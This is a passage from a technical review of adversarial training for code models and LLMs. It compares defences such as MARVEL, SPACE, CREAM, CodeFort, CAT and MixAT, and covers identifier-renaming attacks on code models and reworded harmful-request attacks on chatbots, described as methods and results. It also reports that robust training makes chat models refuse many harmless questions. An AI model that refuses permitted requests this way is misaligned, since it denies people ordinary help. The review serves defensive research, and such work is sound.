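Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Mutual Learning-Based Framework for Enhancing Robustness of Code Models via Adversarial Training*, introduced MARVEL to gain robustness without losing clean accuracy. They start with two identical copies of a code model. One trains on perturbed embeddings, the other on clean ones, and each also learns from the other's predictions. Liu, Lau and colleagues (2021), in *Mutual Adversarial Training*, had already studied whether models can teach each other robustness. MARVEL works as follows:

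1. A parser finds the identifiers. MARVEL draws a vector of Gaussian noise for each one and adds the same vector at every occurrence.
2. The noisy model runs on the perturbed program, and the gradient of its loss moves the noise in the direction that raises the loss. With the default setting, this happens three times.
3. The clean model runs on the original program.
4. Both models update their weights, using the correct label and each other's predictions.
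5. After training, Wang and colleagues freeze both models, join their final vectors end to end, and train a new classifier on the result.

The gradient therefore enters in the same way as in SPACE, through a few normalised steps up the loss. The starting point is different, since SPACE starts from zero. MARVEL also scales the starting noise by attention, the weights with which a transformer decides how strongly each position draws on the others. If identifier $i$ has an average attention score of $s_i$ and the program has $m$ identifiers, MARVEL multiplies its noise by

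$$r_i=\frac{m\,s_i}{\sum_{j=1}^{m}s_j}+1 .$$

For three identifiers with scores of 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02, the factors are 2.5, 1.9 and 1.6. The factors always average 2 and never fall below 1, so even a name that has almost no effect on the model gets a good deal of noise.

The noise for an identifier is a single vector, so all its sub-words presumably move together, whereas SPACE perturbs each sub-word separately. Wang and colleagues don't state the variance of the noise, but the noise could easily be much larger than SPACE's perturbations. Even with a standard deviation of 0.001, the scaled noise on a 768-number embedding would have a typical length of about 0.055, compared with at most 0.001 for SPACE on defect detection.

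The two models learn from each other through their losses:

$$\mathcal{L}_a=(1-\alpha)\,C_a+\alpha\,D(p_c\,\|\,p_a),\qquad \mathcal{L}_c=(1-\alpha)\,C_c+\alpha\,D(p_a\,\|\,p_c)$$

Here $a$ is the noisy model, $c$ is the clean one, $C$ is the ordinary loss on the correct label, and $p$ is a model's output probabilities. $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree and grows as they differ more. Wang and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.3.

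Suppose the clean model gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 and the noisy model gives it 0.6. The noisy model's loss is 0.7 × 0.511 + 0.3 × 0.226 = 0.43, and both terms push its probability up. The clean model's loss is 0.7 × 0.105 + 0.3 × 0.311 = 0.17, and more than half of it comes from the difference between the two models' predictions. Training therefore pushes the clean model to be less confident about any program whose label depends on exact names.

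The printed algorithm updates the noisy model's weights after every gradient step, as in the free adversarial training of Shafahi and colleagues, whereas SPACE keeps the weights fixed until the last pass. The printed algorithm contains some obvious misprints, such as calculating the clean model's probabilities with the noisy model, so the released code is a better guide to the details.

### Forty-five attacks

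Wang and colleagues tested CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT and UniXcoder, a 2022 model that can work as an encoder, a decoder or both. They used five datasets: one for authorship attribution, one for vulnerability detection (the same Devign functions that Li and colleagues used), one for predicting how a programming contest submission fails, and two for classifying programs by what they do. They attacked each model on each dataset with MHM, ALERT and CODA, for a total of 45 combinations.

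They compared MARVEL with SPACE and with CREAM, a method that doesn't perturb embeddings. In *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, Gao, Gao and colleagues (2022) developed CREAM because names can both inform and mislead a model. In their example, a model correctly names a function "sort" but calls it "open" after they rename the variable `arr` to `f`, probably because `f` often stands for a file in the training data.

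CREAM runs one model on three versions of each program: the full code, the code without identifiers, and the identifiers alone. During training, it learns to predict the label from all three. At prediction time, it adds up the scores but gives less weight to the score from identifiers alone. Suppose the label "sort" leads "open" by 1 point without identifiers and by 0.5 with the full code, but trails by 2 on identifiers alone. With equal weights, "open" wins by 0.5. If CREAM halves the weight of the identifier score, "sort" wins by 0.5.

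In Gao and colleagues' own tests on defect detection, CREAM raised CodeBERT's accuracy from 63.47% to 64.05% on the original programs and from 57.24% to 62.01% on randomly renamed ones. Most of the gain on renamed programs came from training on the three versions, since accuracy was already 61.31% without the reduced weight.

These are the average attack success rates from Wang and colleagues' experiments, over five datasets and three attacks:

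| Model | Undefended | SPACE | CREAM | MARVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 58.90% | 60.23% | 44.93% | 30.20% |
| GraphCodeBERT | 63.66% | 65.59% | – | 34.24% |
| UniXcoder | 55.79% | 62.82% | 42.12% | 28.55% |

CREAM has no result for GraphCodeBERT because splitting the code breaks the data-flow graph that GraphCodeBERT needs. MARVEL beats SPACE in all 45 combinations, by an average of 31.88 points, and CREAM in 28 of 30. Its average lead over CREAM is 14.15 points across all 30 combinations. The abstract gives 15.33 points because it leaves out the two combinations where CREAM did better.

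MARVEL's protection varies a lot by task. It lowers the average attack success rate from 41% to 9% on the Java programs and from 43% to 16% on the Python ones, but only from 81% to 65% on vulnerability detection, where CODA still succeeds on 80% to 88% of the functions it attacks.

MARVEL's effect on clean accuracy ranges from a loss of 1.47 points to a gain of 3.03, and the largest gain is outside the ±2.43 range given in the abstract. Accuracy stays roughly the same on average, with a gain of 0.15 points, but it falls in all six tests of classifying programs by function. In the ten settings that include CREAM, CREAM gains 1.45 points on average while MARVEL loses 0.30, so CREAM may suit a developer who cares more about clean accuracy than about resisting attacks.

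### SPACE does much worse here

SPACE lowers the attack success rate in only 20 of the 45 combinations, and on average it makes all three models slightly easier to attack. This is hard to reconcile with earlier results on the same Devign functions:

| Experiment | ALERT, without → with SPACE | MHM, without → with SPACE |
|---|---|---|
| GraphCodeBERT, Li and colleagues | 76.95% → 65.89% | 55.17% → 44.32% |
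| GraphCodeBERT, Wang and colleagues | 80.58% → 75.96% | 87.40% → 84.34% |
| CodeBERT, Han and colleagues | 46.80% → 29.85% | 36.12% → 23.40% |
| CodeBERT, Wang and colleagues | 58.70% → 61.58% | 71.11% → 84.86% |

Part of the difference may come from the attacks. MHM succeeds far more often against Wang and colleagues' undefended models than against the others, so they probably ran a stronger version of it. They also attacked each defended model directly. Han and colleagues may not have done so, in which case their figures make SPACE look more effective than it is.

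Neither explanation accounts for a rise of almost 14 points under MHM. Wang and colleagues stood to benefit from a weak baseline, and they acknowledge that they may have made mistakes in extending SPACE and CREAM to new models and datasets. But GraphCodeBERT on Devign was SPACE's original setting, so it needed no extension, and SPACE's benefit there under ALERT was still less than half of what Li and colleagues reported. The survey *Security of Language Models for Code* (2024) repeats the original claim that SPACE keeps models robust against MHM and ALERT, but after these results that claim needs another independent test.

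The clean results agree better. SPACE raised GraphCodeBERT's accuracy on Devign by 2.09 points, almost the same as in the original paper (2.06). CodeBERT gained only 0.18 points, compared with 3.93 in the original paper and 2.37 in Han and colleagues' experiments. Wang and colleagues' undefended CodeBERT was more accurate, at 64.39%, than those in the other two studies, which supports the suspicion that a low baseline inflated the original paper's estimate. Across all 15 combinations of model and dataset, SPACE raised accuracy in ten and lowered it in four, with an average gain of 0.26 points.

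### Which parts of MARVEL help?

To find out, Wang and colleagues removed parts of MARVEL and repeated the authorship test. Averaged over the three models, and for attack success also over the three attacks, the results are:

| Version | Clean accuracy | Average ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 81.8% | 65.6% |
| One model, perturbed embeddings | 75.8% | 37.4% |
| Two models, both perturbed | 76.5% | 24.0% |
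| Two models, both clean | 83.3% | 76.8% |
| Full training, then only the noisy model | 78.8% | 22.6% |
| Full training, then only the clean model | 84.1% | 42.1% |
| MARVEL | 83.1% | 20.0% |

This test has only 132 files, so one file changes a model's accuracy by 0.76 points, and small differences mean little. Still, mutual learning clearly gives no protection without perturbations, and UniXcoder even became much easier to attack when both models were clean.

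The clean copy mainly restores accuracy. A single model trained on perturbed embeddings loses six points, and adding a second perturbed model barely helps, while MARVEL ends up slightly above the undefended model. But a second model may not be necessary, since SPACE uses one model with a clean pass in every update and averaged 82.3% in the same authorship test. Wang and colleagues didn't try MARVEL's noise with a clean pass in a single model. If that worked, it would take less compute than using two models.

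The row for the clean model alone is perhaps the most useful. This model never received a perturbed program, but learning from the noisy model made it considerably harder to attack. A developer could discard the noisy model after training and keep only the clean one, which runs at the ordinary speed, is more accurate than before, and achieves about half of MARVEL's reduction in attack success.

The noisy model may have learned less than its stronger result suggests. MARVEL keeps adding Gaussian noise at prediction time, though without gradient steps. If it draws new noise for each prediction, an attack such as ALERT gets unreliable information about which names lower the model's confidence. An attacker could reduce the effect of the noise by sending the same program several times and averaging the answers. Wang and colleagues don't test such an attack or say whether the noise stays fixed.

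Wang and colleagues do test the number of gradient steps. Models trained with at least one step resisted attacks better than models trained with only the starting noise, so the gradient helps. But the starting noise seems to provide most of the protection. For CodeBERT, the plotted attack success rates all fall on a scale that ends at 17.6%, with or without gradient steps, while the three attacks succeeded on 38% to 85% of files against the undefended model. This fits the experiment in which random noise under SPACE's rules gave about two thirds of SPACE's protection against ALERT. However, the printed algorithm would take a gradient step even in the setting that the paper describes as having none.

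No one has tested the attention weighting against a version with equal noise for every identifier, though this would be easy to do. Until someone does, there is no reason to attribute any of MARVEL's improvement to attention.

MARVEL takes about twice the memory of ordinary fine-tuning and about four times as long, both in training and at prediction. For CodeBERT on authorship attribution, training took 5.7 times as long with three gradient steps and 8 times as long with five. SPACE needs no extra computation at prediction, so MARVEL's disadvantage grows with the number of programs a developer checks. MARVEL still needs much less computation than ENBECOME, which runs the model on 100 copies of every program. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Han and colleagues compared MARVEL with RoPGen, so it is unclear which protects better.

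### EDAT-MLT and types of vulnerability

In *Improving vulnerability type prediction and line-level detection via adversarial training-based data augmentation*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) use embedding perturbations to train a model to classify vulnerabilities into 91 types, such as buffer overflow or SQL injection, and to identify the lines that cause them. Both tasks are harder than deciding whether a function is defective. The perturbations are meant to make up for the small number of examples of the rarer types.

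Their method, EDAT-MLT, combines embedding training (EDAT) with multi-task learning (MLT), in which one encoder learns both tasks at once. The embedding training has five steps:

1. The model converts the program into embeddings.
2. A parser extracts the identifiers, and each receives Gaussian noise whose variance is proportional to its attention score. An identifier with four times the score therefore gets noise twice as large.
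3. Three steps of projected gradient descent adjust the noise to raise the loss.
4. A check based on the program's syntax tree and dependency graph rejects perturbations that would change its behaviour.
5. The model trains on the perturbed embeddings. Its loss covers both tasks and includes a penalty if a perturbation changes its predictions.

Chen and colleagues cite neither SPACE nor MARVEL, but the three methods have much in common:

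| | SPACE | MARVEL | EDAT-MLT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbs only identifiers | Yes | Yes | Yes, a selection |
| Same perturbation at every occurrence | Yes | Yes | Not stated |
| Start | Zero | Noise scaled by attention | Noise scaled by attention |
| Gradient steps by default | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Source of clean training | First of three passes | Second model | Unclear |
| Noise at prediction | No | Yes | Not described |
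| Tested under attack | Yes | Yes | No |

The source of clean training is unclear because the printed algorithm updates two models, while the text describes only one.

### Checking a vector against a dependency graph

A program dependency graph records which statements use values that others compute and which decide whether others run. Chen and colleagues use it to make sure that "renamed variables do not alter control or data dependencies", but their method perturbs embeddings and doesn't rename any variables. A perturbed embedding has no source text to parse, and the original program's graph stays the same whatever vector the trainer adds.

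The check may select identifiers before training, for instance by leaving out the names of library functions. Chen and colleagues describe such a filter based on the syntax tree. The check may also use the dependency graph to find which occurrences of a name refer to the same variable, so that all of them receive the same perturbation, as SPACE's rule requires.

A third possibility is to find the real name nearest to each perturbed vector and check the program with that name. For small perturbations, the nearest name would usually be the original one, so the program would pass automatically. The paper doesn't describe such a step, and the printed algorithm has no line that rejects a perturbation. The check therefore gives no more assurance than SPACE's rules that a perturbed vector preserves the program's meaning.

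### Large gains, but no attack

Chen and colleagues tested their method on Big-Vul, a collection of C and C++ functions from 348 open-source projects. The table shows how F1 on vulnerability types rises as they add each part:

| Model | Single task | With multi-task learning | With embedding training as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 48.57 | 59.65 | 72.81 |
| GraphCodeBERT | 51.85 | 62.58 | 73.94 |
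| CodeT5 | 54.56 | 64.27 | 74.76 |

Embedding training raises the score of CodeT5, which has both an encoder and a decoder, by 10.49 points, and that of CodeBERT by 13.16. The CodeT5 gain is measured from a starting score of 64.27, which appears in two places in the results. The introduction gives the starting score as 62.47, which would make the gain 12.29 points.

The embedding training also helps locate vulnerable lines. With it, CodeBERT places a vulnerable line among its ten most suspicious lines in 73.28% of cases, up from 62.13%. A reviewer who follows its ranking reads an average of 2.8 harmless lines before reaching a vulnerable one, down from 6.2.

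These gains are several times larger than any SPACE achieved on defect detection. Rare vulnerability types may leave more room for improvement, but Chen and colleagues report neither separate results for these types nor repeated runs. If the version without embedding training also lacks the extra penalty and the second model in the printed algorithm, the difference between the two versions reflects all three changes, not just the perturbations.

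The ablation doesn't separate random noise from gradient steps or test equal noise for all identifiers, so it can't settle the questions that MARVEL leaves open. It does show that size matters. For CodeT5, F1 was 73.42 with a perturbation limit of 0.01, 74.76 with 0.02 and 71.14 with 0.05. (Elsewhere, the paper gives the limit in the ablation as 0.03.)

Chen and colleagues write that their method makes models more robust to renaming and obfuscation, but they only measured it on unmodified functions. They didn't run MHM or ALERT, or randomly rename the variables in the test set as Gao and colleagues did for CREAM. The EDAT-MLT results are therefore evidence that perturbing identifiers can improve accuracy on a new task, but the method's effect on robustness remains untested.

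## Does the approach carry over to large generative code models?

Li et al., Han et al. and Wang et al. did not use SPACE to train a large code-generating model, and the main studies of robust code generation rewrite prompts instead of perturbing embeddings. It is therefore unknown whether SPACE would help a code generator. Embedding perturbations have made general language models harder to attack with a fraction of the usual computation. But the correct answer never changed in those experiments, whereas renaming a variable in a code-generation prompt can change which code is correct.

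### When the answer has to change too

*CodeFort* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with a function that finds the largest divisor of `n`. The prompt ends with `for i in reversed(range(n)):`, and the model should continue with `if n % i == 0: return i`. If a programmer renames `i` to `b` in the prompt, the continuation must also use `b`, because otherwise it would refer to a variable that doesn't exist.

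Zhang and colleagues call such changes context-sensitive. Replacing a word in the function's description with a synonym is context-free, because the original continuation is still correct.

SPACE was designed for tasks where perturbing the input doesn't change the answer, and it produces no new name to use in the continuation. The missing name hardly matters with steps as short as those Li and colleagues used. But if the perturbations were large enough to move the embedding of `i` to that of `b`, the model would learn to write `i` after reading something like `b`, when it should write `b`.

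Two parts of the method would probably have to change, the first being where the perturbation is applied. A generative model generates one sub-word at a time and takes its earlier output as input. During training, it takes the correct continuation as input instead. The perturbation for `i` would therefore have to be applied to its occurrences in both the prompt and the continuation, or one variable would again have two different embeddings.

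The other is the loss, which becomes a sum over all the sub-words of the answer. For a prompt of $p$ sub-words, it could be

$$\mathcal{L}(\delta)=-\sum_{t>p} w_t\,\log p_\theta\big(x_t\mid E_{<t}+\delta_{<t}\big),$$

where $x_t$ is the correct sub-word at position $t$, and $E_{<t}$ and $\delta_{<t}$ are the embeddings and perturbations of everything before it. The weight $w_t$ is 0 if $x_t$ belongs to a perturbed identifier and 1 otherwise. Without these weights, the gradient could raise the loss simply by making the names harder to predict, which says little about whether the model understands the program.

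With these weights, the perturbed passes would not train the model to choose the right variable, which is a large part of writing correct code. SPACE's first pass uses the clean program, so that pass could keep the full loss. This is only a sketch and would need testing.

### Three passes or four thousand

CodeBERT has about 125 million weights, while the largest model in the CodeFort experiments, CodeGen-6B, has about 6 billion. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned CodeGen-6B for 5,000 updates on batches of 256 programs, or 1.28 million programs in total. With three passes per update, as in FreeLB, SPACE would triple this to 3.84 million passes. That is a lot of computation, but it is feasible for anyone with the resources for the original run.

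Searching for harmful rewrites would take far more computation, so Zhang and colleagues left adversarial training out of their experiments. They estimate that one existing attack would need at least 4,096 runs of the model for each input of 4,096 sub-words. For 1.28 million programs, that is more than 5 billion runs. If embedding perturbations work on large generative models, they would save much more computation there than they do on CodeBERT.

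### What CodeFort trains on

Without a search, Zhang and colleagues rewrite programs at random and look for better ways to learn from the results. They compare these strategies:

- **Data augmentation** replaces 25% of the training programs with rewritten versions.
- **Masking** leaves typos and inserted dead code out of the loss, so that the model learns to read them but not to write them.
- **Batch augmentation** adds the rewritten programs to the batch and keeps the originals.
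- **Logit pairing** penalises differences between the model's predictions on the original and rewritten programs, at the sub-words that the rewrite left unchanged.
- **Name dropout** hides 10% of variable and function names from the model's attention and penalises the resulting change in its predictions.
- **Contrastive learning**, which ClawSAT also uses, compares whole programs, sub-words or names.

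The final version of CodeFort combines masking, batch augmentation, logit pairing and name dropout. Zhang and colleagues tested it on 1,138 Python problems, where the finished function has to pass a set of tests. To calculate the robust pass rate, they took the worst result over ten altered versions of each prompt, then averaged across four kinds of change: to the description, function name, syntax and layout.

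| Training | CodeGen-350M | CodeGen-2B | CodeGen-6B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 4.32 | 11.72 | 13.71 | 9.92 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 7.52 | 16.66 | 20.19 | 14.79 |
| Data augmentation | 10.64 | 22.90 | 28.06 | 20.53 |
| CodeFort | 12.51 | 23.15 | 29.56 | 21.74 |

CodeFort raises the average from 14.79 to 21.74, but simple data augmentation alone achieves 83% of that gain. On unaltered prompts, the average pass rate falls slightly, from 36.85 to 36.18. It falls for the two larger models and rises for the smallest.

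The ablations, which use only the smallest model, also show modest effects. For context-free changes, masking raised the robust pass rate from 10.64 to 11.10. Batch augmentation reached 11.01, compared with 10.48 for masked data augmentation with the same share of rewritten programs, and adding logit pairing raised it to 11.48. Name dropout, the strategy most like SPACE because it disturbs only names, added 0.19 points. Contrastive learning on whole programs added 0.27 points to ordinary fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues found this small gain surprising because contrastive learning had worked well on encoders.

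### Dead code improves, renaming doesn't

Nearly two thirds of CodeFort's average gain comes from changes to syntax. This category includes renaming variables, so it might seem that CodeFort solves the problem SPACE was built for. The separate results for CodeGen-6B show otherwise:

| Change to the prompt | Ordinary fine-tuning | CodeFort |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.91 | 53.16 |
| Dead code inserted | 3.32 | 41.16 |
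| `for` loop changed to `while` | 50.35 | 50.81 |
| Variable renamed (hardest of three tests) | 37.07 | 36.03 |

The ordinary model fails almost completely when dead code is inserted, and CodeFort restores most of the lost performance. Renaming in the hardest test lowers performance by about 17 points with or without CodeFort. The results for the two smaller models are similar, with changes of about one point in either direction.

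This leaves a clear gap for a method that targets names, though SPACE might not fill it. CodeFort's training data included renamed programs with correctly renamed continuations, and these did not help. Perhaps too few programs were renamed, since each rewritten program had at most two of the available kinds of change. Or perhaps removing a descriptive name takes away useful information that no training can restore.

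### Typos and paraphrases

Liu, Foundjem and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks*, changed only the description of the programming task. They fine-tuned CodeGen-2B, StarCoder with 1 and 3 billion weights, DeepSeek-Coder with 1.3 billion, and CodeLlama with 7 billion. They trained CodeLlama at two levels of numerical precision and count it as two models. The changes had three levels:

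- **Character level:** typos, swapped letters and changes of case.
- **Word level:** added synonyms, substituted synonyms and different inflections.
- **Sentence level:** translation into another language and back, and changes of tense.

The study measures clean performance by pass@1, the percentage of problems that the model's first answer solves. It measures robustness by relative degradation, which is the share of this performance that the model loses when the description changes. These are the averages on HumanEval, a set of Python problems:

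| Training | Pass@1, original | Pass@1, altered | Relative degradation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 26.1% | 6.2% | 78.2% |
| Fine-tuning on original descriptions | 30.9% | 26.3% | 12.8% |
| Fine-tuning on altered descriptions | 29.9% | 26.8% | 8.2% |

According to Liu and colleagues, training on altered descriptions usually lowers pass@1 on the original problems by 1% to 3% compared with ordinary fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning accounts for 20.1 of the 20.6 points of improvement on altered problems. CodeFort's results also show a benefit from ordinary fine-tuning, though a smaller one. Comparing a robustly trained generator only with the original model would therefore greatly overstate the effect of robust training.

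Relative degradation can also improve only because a model does worse on the original problems. For the smaller StarCoder, it falls from 15.96% to 12.38%, but the share of original problems solved drops from 21.3% to 20.2%, and the model solves slightly fewer altered problems than after ordinary fine-tuning, 17.7% instead of 17.9%.

DeepSeek-Coder is a clearer exception, because training on altered descriptions made it worse on both original and altered problems and raised its relative degradation from 12.23% to 15.20%. After either kind of fine-tuning, CodeGen-2B did slightly better on altered problems than on original ones, and its performance on the original problems did not drop. Training on sentence-level changes did not significantly improve robustness across the models.

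Mixing original and altered descriptions worked best when 50% to 70% were altered. Doubling the training set helped most models, but tripling it generally did not help further. Liu and colleagues did not alter variable or function names, so their results are not direct evidence about renaming.

### Perturbing the embeddings of language models

Outside code, developers have mainly used embedding perturbations to stop chatbots from answering harmful requests. An attacker may reword such a request or add text to it until the model complies. Mazeika and colleagues developed R2D2, which trains a model on these attacks as text. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024), Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues later perturbed the embeddings instead.

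Their method, CAT, takes ten gradient steps on the embeddings of each harmful request in the training data to make a harmful answer more likely. It then updates the model to make a refusal more likely and the harmful answer less likely. CAT also trains on ordinary conversations so that the model stays useful. Unlike SPACE, it perturbs every token freely, up to a limit per token of between 5% and 10% of the average length of the model's embeddings, depending on the model.

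R2D2 needs 2,570 forward and backward passes to create one adversarial example, and CAT needs 20. A second version of CAT, called CAPO, replaces the ordinary conversations with a loss that keeps the model close to its original behaviour. Xhonneux and colleagues calculate that training with R2D2 takes 299 times as many passes as training with CAPO. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) also gives the computation needed to search for adversarial text as the reason to perturb embeddings.

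Ten steps still make training take roughly ten times as long as ordinary fine-tuning, though. A one-step version of CAPO was about as robust, with a slightly worse balance between robustness and usefulness.

Xhonneux and colleagues tested CAT on five models with 2 to 7 billion weights. It made all five more robust on average against attacks that change the text, but one type of attack still often succeeded against two of them. Fine-tuning one model with CAPO's loss but no perturbations gave no robustness, so the perturbations were essential, unlike in the experiments by Liu and colleagues.

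Xhonneux and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under text attacks. This may be only weak evidence that protection carries over from embeddings to text, because their p-value of 0.0075 is consistent with a sample of only four models.

These results are encouraging for SPACE, but CAT's task is closer to defect detection than to writing code. CAT trains the model to answer every harmful request with the same sentence, "Sorry, I can't do that," which stays correct however the attacker rewords the request. Success at this task therefore doesn't show that a code generator would learn to use a new variable name.

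### Perturbations around real rewrites

*MixAT* (2025) rewords a harmful request, then perturbs the embeddings of the reworded version, so the perturbations start from something an attacker might write. In some batches, it perturbs the embeddings of the original requests instead.

The table gives results for Zephyr-7B, a chat model. The first column of figures shows the percentage of harmful requests for which at least one of several attacks succeeded. MMLU tests general knowledge, and XSTest uses harmless questions that resemble harmful ones.

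| Training | At least one attack succeeds | MMLU | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0 | 56.2 | 98.8 |
| Text attacks (R2D2) | 77.5 | 56.1 | 33.6 |
| Reworded requests only | 77.5 | 56.4 | 94.0 |
| Embedding perturbations only (CAT) | 70.0 | 54.8 | 50.8 |
| Reworded requests and perturbations, separately | 22.5 | 56.1 | 47.2 |
| Perturbations around reworded requests (MixAT) | 15.0 | 55.8 | 74.0 |

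Either method alone leaves most requests open to some attack, but combining them protects far more. Perturbing the reworded requests protects slightly more of them than training on the two kinds of change separately. The attack figures are all multiples of 2.5%, which suggests a test of 40 requests. If so, the difference between these two ways of combining the methods is only three requests. Latent adversarial training, which perturbs the model's hidden layers instead of its embeddings, left between 52.5% and 97.5% of requests vulnerable, depending on the version.

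MixAT takes about as long as methods that only perturb embeddings. Adding examples from a token-by-token search lowered its figure from 15.0% to 7.5%, but took eight times as much computation.

The loss of usefulness is easy to miss. MMLU scores barely change, but MixAT lowers Zephyr's XSTest score by almost 25 points because the model refuses many harmless questions. For Llama3-8B, the XSTest score drops from 98.0 to 40.0. Xhonneux and colleagues warn that standard benchmarks often leave out the chat format in which a model refuses, which makes the model look more useful than it is. Robust training could similarly make a code generator write safe but unhelpful code, so a test would need to include ordinary programming tasks in the format developers use.

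MixAT also suggests a way around SPACE's difficulty with names. A trainer could rename a variable in both the prompt and the continuation, then apply SPACE's perturbations to the renamed program. Renaming would provide a correct answer and cover names whose embeddings are far from the original, while the perturbations would make the model less sensitive to small changes around each name's embedding. CodeFort already produces suitable pairs of renamed prompts and continuations at random. Comparing this combination with renaming alone, using the same amount of computation, would show whether the perturbations add anything.

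### Renamed identifiers still mislead newer models

Larger models still need better defences. In August 2026, *Vulnerable Code Search* reported tests of four embedding models that rank functions for an English query. The researchers renamed identifiers in 10% of the irrelevant functions to make them look relevant. The mean reciprocal rank fell from 74–87 to below 10 for all four models, including the commercial Voyage-code-3.

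That test was severe because each query had its own set of misleading functions. In another test, 20 queries shared one collection of 500 functions, 20 of which were misleading. The score of Nomic-embed-code, one of the larger models, fell from 81.2 to 66.8, though the right function usually stayed among the top five results.

Generative models did better but were still vulnerable to renamed identifiers. They had to pick the function that matched a detailed description, and the researchers renamed identifiers in only two of the wrong candidates. Averaged over five programming languages, GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy fell from 94.6% to 77.0% and Gemini-3.1-Pro's from 95.0% to 78.0%. The attack favours names that resemble words in the description, and the models relied on these names too heavily. OpenAI and Google have since announced newer models, which may do better.

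The same study tried fine-tuning CodeT5+, the smallest of the four embedding models, as a defence. Before fine-tuning, an attack raised the similarity between a query and an irrelevant function by 39.90 points, on a scale where the maximum is 100. Training only for robustness largely stopped the attack, but the share of queries with the right function in the top five fell from 88.0% to 42.6%.

A mixed version kept search quality high, at 89.4%, and reduced the rise caused by the old adversarial examples to 4.00. But when the researchers attacked the fine-tuned model directly, the rise was 34.70, almost as large as before training. The defence removed 90% of the attack's effect when measured on old examples, but only 13% against an attacker who adapted. A test of SPACE on a code generator would therefore have to search for new adversarial prompts after training.
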